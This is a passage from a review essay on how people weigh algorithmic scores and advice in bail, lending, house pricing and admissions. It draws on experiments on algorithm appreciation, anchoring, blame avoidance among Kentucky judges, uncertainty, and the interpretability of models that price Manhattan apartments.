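Evidence on gaps between groups is also mixed. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports that overrides may reduce racial disparities in child welfare, but that judges' overrides in pretrial decisions more often favour white defendants. Whether discretion or the score appears to narrow the gap also depends on the comparison. In Allegheny, the gap was smaller when staff used their discretion alongside the score than it would have been with the tool alone, and smaller than when staff worked without the tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compared staff with and without a score in a field experiment in another child protection system, and found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, where Black children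 feature in more than half of reports.

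## Why people follow a score

A loan officer may follow a default-risk score because it predicts better than she does. That is a sensible reason, but it no longer holds if the score turns out to be poor. She may also follow the score because it was the first number she saw, or because nobody will blame her if a loan with a good score goes bad, and those reasons apply just as much to a poor score. Counting how often she follows the score won't show why she does it. The most informative studies hold the score fixed and change something else, such as its label or the consequences of ignoring it.

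### Belief that an algorithm is more accurate

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 lay people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a suggested figure of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the rest read that it was those participants' average estimate. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 guesses. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess towards the suggested figure as a fraction of the gap between them, averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

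Logg and colleagues use the term *algorithm appreciation* for people's tendency to give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. Participants who forecast the chart positions of songs gave a weight of 0.37 to advice they thought came from an algorithm and 0.21 to advice they thought came from people. When participants predicted how one stranger would rate another as a romantic partner, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mostly through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the romance experiment. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

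The participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, so these results don't necessarily contradict the research on algorithm aversion. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments, the aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm err. People also choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to stake a bonus on an estimate of how a US state ranked for airline passengers. Given a choice between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. A loan officer weighing a score against her own view of an applicant faces the second choice.

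Because the advice was identical, people can't have been responding to better numbers, but this does not show that they believed the algorithm was more accurate. They may just have thought little of anonymous strangers. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) examined that belief more directly in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, which reports experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers. They also gave identical advice under two labels, and they asked participants whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task. For dating paintings, recognising American cities and guessing incomes from census data, 62% to 67% favoured the AI, and participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as AI. For spotting sarcasm, 80% favoured people, and the human label prompted more changes. Among participants who changed their answers, the size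 of the change was similar under both labels.

So people do not seem to have a general liking for machines. They judge which source suits the task, and may judge bail or lending differently from sarcasm. The evidence covers only four tasks, though, and the belief that one source suited a task better was not entirely rational. Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate, whichever label it carried, so anyone who took that figure at face value had no reason to treat the two labels differently.

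People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one person, chosen at random from a pool of 314, or from an algorithm that drew on all 314. Participants should have moved their estimates about halfway toward one stranger's guess and nearly all the way toward the average of 314. They moved 24% of the way toward the person's guess and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's.

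Professionals behaved differently from lay people. In 2016, Logg and colleagues put four questions to 301 online workers and 70 American national-security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. One question was the weight estimate, and the others asked for forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the online workers' when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the professionals ignoring the algorithm's advice.

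This is weak evidence that experienced decision-makers defer too little. The two groups differed in more than expertise: 67 of the 70 professionals were men, they were older on average, and they competed for an iPad rather than $10. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, one of which happened although the advised probability was 12%. The professionals also read only that the estimate came from "an algorithm", whereas a judge or loan officer usually knows more about the score and may have used it for years.

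### Judging a score without seeing its results

People should judge a score's accuracy by its track record, but in fields such as admissions, decision-makers may see little of it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people use instead.

Lu and Yin asked online workers to read profiles from real speed-dating events and predict whether one person wanted to see the other again. The workers made a prediction, saw another that they understood to come from a machine-learning model, and then gave a final answer. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions themselves. In the first experiment, with 301 workers, the first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. The model agreed with the usual human answer in 40% of these cases for one group, 70% for another and 100% for a third. All three models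 were right 70% of the time, but the workers weren't told this.

Everyone then received the same model predictions on 10 more cases, which people found harder to judge. When participants disagreed with the model, those who had seen complete agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen 40% agreement, by about half a standard deviation. Their final answers also matched the model's wrong predictions more often. They rated the model as more accurate and more competent, in effect judging it by how often it had matched their own confident answers.

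Relying on a model more because it agrees with you is risky, since it may share your mistakes. In the study, most people were confidently wrong about 6 of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with them was wrong about the same 6. The model with 40% agreement was right about all 6 and made its mistakes on other cases, so it could have corrected people's errors, but they relied on it less. Similarly, a loan officer who overrates applicants with steady salaries could come to depend on a credit model that overrates them too.

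Participants seem to have used the model's agreement with them as a stand-in for its accuracy, and dropped it once they had the real figure. In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new workers, after the opening cases, that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time, without giving case-by-case feedback. Participants then relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on its own. This counts against the explanation that they simply enjoyed being agreed with.

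In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt about the cases where they agreed with the model and the cases where they disagreed. People relied on the model less when they felt sure about the cases where they disagreed with it, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the analysis covers only 308 of the 402 participants, and the finding is less secure than the others.

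### The first number seen

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have seen, even when it carries no information. In a 1974 demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found the same effect in legal professionals, who threw loaded dice that always totalled 3 or 9 before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 proposed about five.

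If dice can influence a criminal sentence, a bad score presumably can too. But a score normally carries information, so moving toward it does not prove anchoring. Logg's weight experiment partly separates anchoring from the effect of the algorithm label. Everyone saw the figure of 163, which should have anchored both groups equally, so anchoring cannot explain why people moved further when the figure was labelled as an algorithm's. It might explain part of the 0.30 measured under the human label.

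Experiments of this kind may also understate how much people anchor on a score, because participants commit to a guess before they see the advice, and that guess becomes an anchor too. A house buyer who looks up the Zestimate before the first viewing has no earlier guess.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of American sentencing guidelines, a paper-based forerunner of today's algorithmic recommendations. They looked at real cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that errors in either direction affected the sentence the judge gave. The judges may have anchored on the number, or they may have reasonably assumed that the arithmetic was correct.

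### Saving time

Accepting a score takes a moment, while checking it against a file may take half an hour. If the score is accurate and the file would rarely change the decision, an officer does better to spend her time on the doubtful applications. But this doesn't work if she can't tell which ones are doubtful, or if her workload leaves no time to check them.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), varied how many seconds online workers had to predict whether a student would pass or fail, with a model's prediction in view. People with more time were more likely to reject the prediction when it was wrong. That looks like evidence that hurry causes over-reliance, but the researchers designed the experiment as a test of anchoring, on the theory that moving away from a first number takes time. The two explanations predict the same result here, and both may be right.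 Nor does a limit of a few seconds say much about a loan officer with forty files to clear by Friday, who can choose where to spend the time. (Whether hard or uncertain cases strengthen any of these reasons is a separate matter.)

### Protection from blame

Because outcomes are seen only for defendants who are released, a judge's mistaken releases can come to light but mistaken detentions cannot. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggests that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher than they should be. A recommendation to be lenient could counteract this, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong.

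Albright, an economist at the same bank, used a change in Kentucky law to test this idea. Kentucky's judges set bail by telephone, usually within a day of the arrest. A court employee called a pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer also had a risk score from 0 to 24, based on a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Judges heard only the score's level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

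On 8 June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges allow defendants at low or moderate risk to be released without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist and the risk levels stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason of just a few words, such as "flight risk".

If judges follow an algorithm only for its predictions, this law should have changed very little, because they already had the risk levels. Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the change among high-risk defendants.

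Her more careful estimate compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points and 14 points present almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. Lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points more likely just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges had always heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because those just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are attributed to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who received lenient bail.

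The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges seeing the prediction for the first time rather than from the recommendation. Albright estimated how much by comparing cases on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same and only the label differed. The label changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. These figures depend on less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates for that period are noisy.

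The easiest cases are the best evidence against the idea that judges follow the recommendation because it informs them. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points on the risk score. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that they are low risk, yet the share given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges learned nothing new about these defendants from the recommendation, but it changed the consequences for a judge who released one and regretted it. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

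The role of blame is still an inference, because Albright has no measure of how much criticism judges expected or received. Some judges may have become more lenient because they felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found release easier, because it had become the default and money bail now required a reason, though two words were enough. Her results show that something other than the prediction changed the decisions, and all of these explanations could hold even if the score predicted poorly.

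The cut-off of 14 that judges were following was a policy choice and was not based on anything in the checklist. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' earlier rate of lenient bail would have applied only to scores below 4. The legislature wanted less money bail and used the score to encourage judges to set it less often. This partly worked. In the cases the recommendation covered, lenient bail rose by 15 points from 31%, so judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of them.

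A recommendation can protect decision-makers from blame, but it can also expose them to blame if they depart from it. Albright recalls that after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. She also cites Hausman's study of immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the US authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. Albright could separate the effect of recommendations from that of predictions in Kentucky, but Hausman could not, because the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

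### Black and white defendants in Kentucky

A recommendation that depends only on the score treats defendants with the same score alike, but judges did not follow it equally often for everyone. In a March 2024 draft of the study, Albright (2024) reports that it raised lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it. (The 2025 version leaves out the racial results. The draft also put the effect on marginal cases at 50%, which Albright later lowered.)

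The checklist's recommendations account for only about a third of the racial gap in lenient bail. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail if judges had always followed the recommendations. The actual gap, across all risk levels, was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal response came from differences between judges. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for a 10-point difference in share.

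Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less from political blame, which would fit the theory about blame. But once she controls for whether a county is rural, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant. City judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, and the statewide gap would still have widened.

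### Judges facing an election

If fear of blame affects how judges use a score, they should use it differently when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

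An approaching election does not make an algorithm more accurate, so a belief in its accuracy probably does not explain such a short-lived change. Following the algorithm more closely also brought little benefit, since the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

Together with the Kentucky result, this finding suggests that blame can make judges either more lenient or harsher. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation made leniency safer, and judges facing voters became harsher when they could lose their seat for releasing a high-risk defendant. But the judges facing voters may simply have wanted to look tough. They would then have detained more people whatever the algorithm recommended, including many high-risk defendants it recommended detaining.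 To show that the recommendation itself mattered, researchers would have to compare defendants just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off, as Albright did, and see whether the gap in their detention rates widens as the election approaches.

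## Does uncertainty make people rely more on a score?

No study appears to have tested whether people rely on scores more in lending, bail, house buying and admissions than in other fields. Researchers would have to measure reliance on one scale in all four, and in some more predictable fields. At present, a house-price experiment measures how far people move their estimates toward the score, while a bail experiment measures how often they switch their decisions. A weight of 0.5, meaning that an estimate moves halfway to the score, is not equivalent to switching in half of all disagreements. The scores also differ in quality. If people followed a good credit model more than a crude reoffending checklist, the quality of the models might explain the difference as well as the fields do.

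In some experiments, people relied more on a score as the outcome got harder to predict, but in others they relied on it less.

### A favourite subject for experiments

The claim may appeal to people partly because these decisions come up so often in the research. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers about people deciding with an algorithm's help. Its table of tasks lists eight papers on predicting reoffending, more than on any other task, along with four on loans, three on house or flat prices and two on university admission.

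These counts mostly reflect which records researchers could get. Reoffending became a popular topic after the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016 and the data became available. Lai and colleagues complain that datasets drive the choice of task, and they contrast this with hiring, which has caused plenty of public concern but little research of this kind because there is little data. A count of eight experiments on reoffending doesn't show whether people relied heavily on the scores. Two of the papers in the table cover both reoffending and loans, but none covers all four fields, and experts seldom took part in the research.

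Lai and colleagues suggest that a task people find harder "may induce higher baseline reliance on the AI". They offer this as a reason to be careful about applying one experiment's results to another task, and give no evidence for it.

### When a hard case is a reason to follow the score

A case can be hard for the person, for the model, or for both, and the sensible response differs. Suppose a buyer's guesses at a house's value typically miss by $40,000 and a model's by $20,000, that neither runs high or low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. The mix with the smallest expected squared error weights each source by the inverse of its own squared error, which gives the score a weight of

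40² ÷ (40² + 20²) = 0.8.

If the house is unusual in a way that doubles only the buyer's typical error, to $80,000, the best weight on the model's estimate rises to 0.94. If it doubles only the model's error, to $40,000, that weight falls to 0.5.

If bidding on the day pushes the price up or down in a way nobody could have predicted, both forecasts of the sale price get worse. The best weight is still 0.8, because the buyer's judgement is as good relative to the model's as it was before. This kind of unpredictability is called aleatoric uncertainty, and by itself it gives a person no reason to rely more or less on a score.

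### Counting people in photographs

The best-known evidence that people rely more on advice when a task is harder comes from *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021). In three preregistered experiments, about 1,500 online workers estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. Each worker saw five hard pictures and five easy ones, which were enlarged corners of hard pictures. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Some workers read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. No real model produced the advice under either label, and in the first two experiments the advice was the correct answer.

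In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.13 higher on hard pictures than on easy ones when the advice carried the crowd label, and about 0.17 higher when it carried the algorithm label. Most of the increase was therefore not specific to algorithms, since people relied more on advice for hard pictures whichever label it carried. The extra increase for the algorithm label was 0.036 to 0.038 in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each worker received both kinds of advice, workers relied significantly more on the algorithm than on the crowd only for hard pictures.

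The workers were also right to rely more on the advice, because their own guesses were worse on the hard pictures while the advice stayed perfect. They were in the same position as the buyer confused by an unusual house.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Workers gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger under the algorithm label (more than 0.14) than under the crowd label (0.11). But the regression implies that they discounted bad advice only on the easy pictures. Someone who cannot tell 2,000 people from 4,000 cannot catch such an error, and the regression implies that on hard pictures workers gave the doubled figure about as much weight as the correct one.

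Bogert and colleagues mention bail among the difficult tasks for which people already use algorithms, and warn decision-makers that they are probably predisposed to rely on them for difficult problems. But their experiment asked people to estimate how many people were in a photograph, which a patient worker could count. A judge can't know in advance whether a defendant will miss a hearing next month, so the finding may not apply to bail. It also conflicts with some earlier experiments. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that Logg, Minson and Moore found no effect of difficulty on algorithm appreciation, and that Abeliuk and colleagues found that forecasters relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

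### Forecasts that chance can spoil

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, studied uncertainty that comes from chance in the outcome itself. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was more unpredictable. In some of the experiments, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. More of them chose their own when the task was more uncertain.

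Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error. People feel a larger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. Suppose an algorithm and a tutor both predict students' exam marks. The algorithm is always off by 4 marks, while the tutor is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half.

| Forecaster | Error | Average error | Average square root of error | Average squared error |
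|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Always 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Tutor | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 |

The tutor has a larger average error than the algorithm and a much larger average squared error, which is what many statistical models minimise. But a person whose displeasure at an error is proportional to its square root will prefer the tutor, because their average displeasure is 1.5 with the tutor and 2 with the algorithm.

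Uncertainty matters here because it stops even the best algorithm from always being exactly right. If marks were completely predictable, that algorithm would never miss, and nobody could beat it however they felt about errors. With enough chance in the outcome, it is hardly ever exactly right. Chance affects the tutor's forecasts too, but people may still hope for a perfect one. According to Chicago Booth, participants preferred their own predictions even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own were more likely to be perfect. The tutor in the table does make some perfect forecasts, but these participants only had to believe that they could.

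*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports a later set of 16 studies that tested the mechanism more directly. In one, 501 online workers predicted the output of a "number machine" that combined three inputs and then randomly added or subtracted 1. After 20 practice rounds, they chose whether their own prediction or a model's would determine their bonus. One group had a model that ignored the random step and so always missed by 1. The other group's model guessed the random step, so it was exactly right half the time and missed by 2 the other half. Both models had the same average error and expected bonus, and both were more accurate than the workers, whose own predictions missed by 1.77 on average. Of the workers whose model always missed by 1, 36% used it, compared with 51% of those whose model was sometimes exactly right.

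People will even pay for exactness. In another of the studies, workers chose between two models after seeing nine forecasts from each, and the bonus fell with the square of the error. One model was exactly right six times and badly wrong three times. It paid less on average than its rival, which avoided large errors, but 87% chose it. There are limits, though. Given a model that always missed by 1 and one that was perfect twice in ten tries but otherwise missed by 4 or 8, 92% took the first. (The square root gives the same answer, with an average cost of 1 against about 1.9.)

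This reasoning applies most naturally to house prices and grades, where a forecast can miss by a little or a lot. In lending, a borrower either repays or defaults. If the loan officer's forecast and the score are both limited to yes or no, every error is the same size, so taking its square root has no effect.

However, a credit score often gives a probability, and a probability between 0 and 1 is never exactly right. Suppose a score gives each borrower in a group a 30% risk of default, and 30% of them do default. The score is off by 0.3 for those who repay and by 0.7 for those who don't. An officer who predicts that everyone will repay is exactly right for 70% of them. If errors are squared, which gives large errors more weight, the score's average is 0.21 and the officer's is 0.30. If we instead take the square root, so that each increase in error matters less than the last, the score's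 average rises to 0.63 and the officer's stays at 0.30. Whether loan officers feel errors in this second way is a guess. Dietvorst cautions that material consequences may change people's preferences, and a judge who releases someone who goes on to kill is unlikely to become less sensitive to error as the mistake gets larger.

### Ordering bread

The 2024 conference paper *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, found the opposite of Dietvorst and Bharti's result, although the uncertainty in its experiment also came from chance. Online workers recruited in 2022 played the manager of a bread shop. Each round, they decided how many loaves to order before they knew the day's demand, which varied between 450 and 550 loaves for one group and between 50 and 950 for the other. Nobody told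 them these ranges.

For 30 rounds, most of the 609 participants also had help from an algorithm that learned from past sales. They entered their own order, saw the algorithm's, and chose one of the two. Those facing uncertain demand chose the algorithm's order 48.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those facing steady demand. Both groups' trust in the algorithm started at about 4.4 or 4.5 on a 7-point scale, but by the end it had fallen to 3.82 with uncertain demand and risen to 4.82 with steady demand. Measuring trust alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that uncertainty made people rely on the algorithm less.

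Participants with uncertain demand may have followed the algorithm more often simply because they had more to gain. When demand is steady, always between 450 and 550, a sensible person's order can hardly be far from the algorithm's, so switching gains little. Always following the algorithm would have earned participants only about 3% more with steady demand, but 27% more with uncertain demand. Even so, participants with uncertain demand rejected it about half the time.

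The adoption figures are also averages over 30 rounds, and the gap in adoption between the two groups narrowed during that time. Altintas and colleagues estimate that it shrank by about 1.1 percentage points a round. On that trend, the gap was about 27 points when the algorithm's help began in round 6 and had closed by about round 30. People facing uncertain demand relied heavily on the algorithm at first, then relied on it less.

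Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the algorithm by how close it came to each day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over many days. With demand anywhere from 50 to 950, even a perfect ordering policy looks wrong on most days. Consistent with this, participants who saw the algorithm's total profit next to their own trusted it more than those who saw only its recommendations, with average trust of 4.48 against 3.49 when demand was uncertain. The participants who saw the profits joined the experiment four months after the others, so the comparison is not strictly randomised. Explaining step by step how the algorithm worked lowered adoption on average, perhaps because participants then thought they could do the calculation better themselves.

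### How far the results conflict

| Task | Source of uncertainty | Alternative to the algorithm | Measure | Effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people in photographs | Effort; the answer is fixed | Advice from a crowd | Weight of advice | More weight on all advice, and slightly more again on the algorithm's |
| Forecasting | Chance | The person's own forecast | Choice between the two | Fewer people choose the algorithm |
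| Ordering bread | Chance | The person's own order | Choice in each round | More people follow the algorithm, but the difference fades |

The photograph and forecasting results are compatible. A person can take more of an algorithm's advice than a crowd's on a hard question and still refuse to let the algorithm decide. A worker with a weight of advice of 0.4 might well keep their own figure if made to choose between the two. People's stated preferences can also differ from what persuades them. In two experiments on forecasting world events, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* found that participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much each kind of advice persuaded them. They responded mainly to how the advice compared with their initial beliefs.

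The bread experiment is harder to reconcile with Dietvorst and Bharti's, since both set a person's own judgement against a better algorithm and both varied the amount of chance. Experience may explain some of the difference. The early rounds of the bread experiment resemble the photograph experiment, in that people who don't know what to do take whatever help is offered. By the later rounds they have seen the algorithm err repeatedly, and studies have often found that people become averse to an algorithm after seeing it err. The number-machine workers had seen 20 rounds of results before they chose. If this is right, uncertainty first raises reliance on an unfamiliar score and then lowers it as errors accumulate, but nobody has tested that sequence in any of the four fields.

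Lenders and admissions officers get feedback much more slowly than a bread shop does, if they get it at all, so their early reliance on a score could last much longer. House buyers get feedback sooner than they do, but most buy too few houses to learn much from it.

The uncertainty of an outcome is also different from the uncertainty an adviser states. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval to an adviser's forecast made people, if anything, more likely to choose it over their own. Experiments on house prices have tested the effect of stating uncertainty about a model's estimate.

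### Newer experiments, and people who decide for a living

In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could leave questions unanswered. They did so 17% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time when they could ask an AI for an answer, and their confidence nearly doubled. This supports the view that people defer to a machine when they have little judgement of their own. But the experiment compared having advice with not having it, so it doesn't show whether people follow advice more closely when they are less sure of the answer. People also can't always abstain. A loan officer who is unsure can ask for more documents, but a judge in a bail hearing usually has to decide.

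*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an aircraft identification task. On the easier rounds, where people could confirm the answer by eye, both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. Military training made no significant difference to how often they rejected correct advice. Without the same analysis for the harder rounds, we can't tell whether people reject correct advice less often when they can't check it themselves.

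Field evidence from professionals gives little support to the claim that uncertainty makes people rely more on a score. The Kentucky law that Albright studied had about as large an effect on the most obvious cases as on low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole. If judges relied on recommendations mainly when unsure, the effect should have been smallest in the obvious cases. In selective college admissions, where the outcome is years away and hard to define, Lee and colleagues found in a randomised field experiment that officers' decisions hardly changed when arbitrary differences between models changed the prediction they saw.

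## House prices with a model's estimate in view

A house sells for a known price, and both a model's estimate and a person's guess can be any dollar amount. Researchers can therefore measure in dollars how far people move toward the estimate and how far their final guesses are from the sale price.

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople paid a few dollars to take part online. They read some facts about each property, saw a model's estimate and entered a price. They weren't buying the houses, and they could lose at most a bonus for a careless guess.

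### Apartments on the Upper West Side

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers predicted what apartments in one part of Manhattan had sold for. The researchers wanted to know whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. The simplest model was a formula:

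Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group saw this formula and its predictions, and another saw only the predictions. Two more groups saw predictions from a model that used eight facts instead of two, one with the model's formula and one without. The last group had no model. Everyone could read all eight facts about each apartment, including its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. The two models gave the same figure, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each, then priced twelve more without feedback.

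On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself. On average, they would have done better to copy its estimate, even though the model's two-fact formula missed those ten prices by an average of about $178,000.

People who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in it than other participants did in the eight-fact model with hidden workings, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But their prices were no closer to the model's.

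### Catching a large mistake

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One real apartment in the test had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, so the formula gave

2 × $350,000 + 750 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000.

The apartment had sold for $649,000. People who saw the model's estimate came closer to that price than the model did, but not as close as people who saw no estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the model's figure. As a group, then, the volunteers relied on the model too little when it was roughly right and too much when it was badly wrong. Green makes the same criticism of human oversight in public agencies.

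The researchers invented another apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't, even though the reason for the error was on their screen. This finding is weakened by the fact that an invented apartment has no sale price, so the researchers could only infer that staying close to the model was a mistake. On the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

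A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results, so participants' unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices probably doesn't explain the first experiment's results.

The fourth experiment tested whether the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Some of its 800 participants saw a notice in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. They moved further from the model's inflated prices than people who saw no notice. Without the notice, people who saw the model's workings again did worse than those who didn't, but with it the difference was no longer significant.

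Such a notice is an easy remedy, but the researchers knew where to put it because they had designed the unusual apartments themselves. They suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases. It would have to rely on recorded facts, so it could not flag an ordinary-looking apartment with a serious leak that nobody had reported.

### A difficulty in measuring reliance

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a person's first guess and the model's figure that the person closes by revising the guess. The average weight did not differ significantly between the simple formula and the eight-fact model with hidden workings, or between the eight-fact model's figures when labelled "Model" and when labelled "Human Expert".

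This seems to conflict with the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues reported. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the label mattered less because participants gained experience with the advice over twelve apartments. Another possible reason is that the human advice in the Logg experiments came from other participants, whom people may have had less reason to respect than an expert.

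A pilot for the third experiment revealed a problem with the measure. Participants guessed an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their guess and went on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-fact formula soon made first guesses close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot.

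Someone who has absorbed the model's formula relies on it heavily, but their first guess is already close to its estimate, so they have little room to move. If they would once have guessed $700,000 but now guess $980,000, and they stay there when the model gives $1 million, their weight of advice is 0, even though the model has already moved their guess by $280,000. In the final version of the experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by collecting all twelve first guesses before mentioning a model. Experiments that alternate guesses and model estimates, including some of those below, may therefore understate reliance.

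### Showing the spread of an estimate

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rather than sale prices. Half of the participants came from an online platform, and the other half were mainly students and researchers. The model was a linear regression based on 75 Zillow listings from November 2019. For each of seven apartments, participants estimated the rent, saw the model's figure, and then gave a second estimate.

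Some participants saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. One group's curve was a narrow bell (a standard deviation of $80) and another's was a wide bell ($250). A third group saw a lopsided curve, and a fourth saw one with two humps. The researchers chose these shapes and drew the curves by hand.

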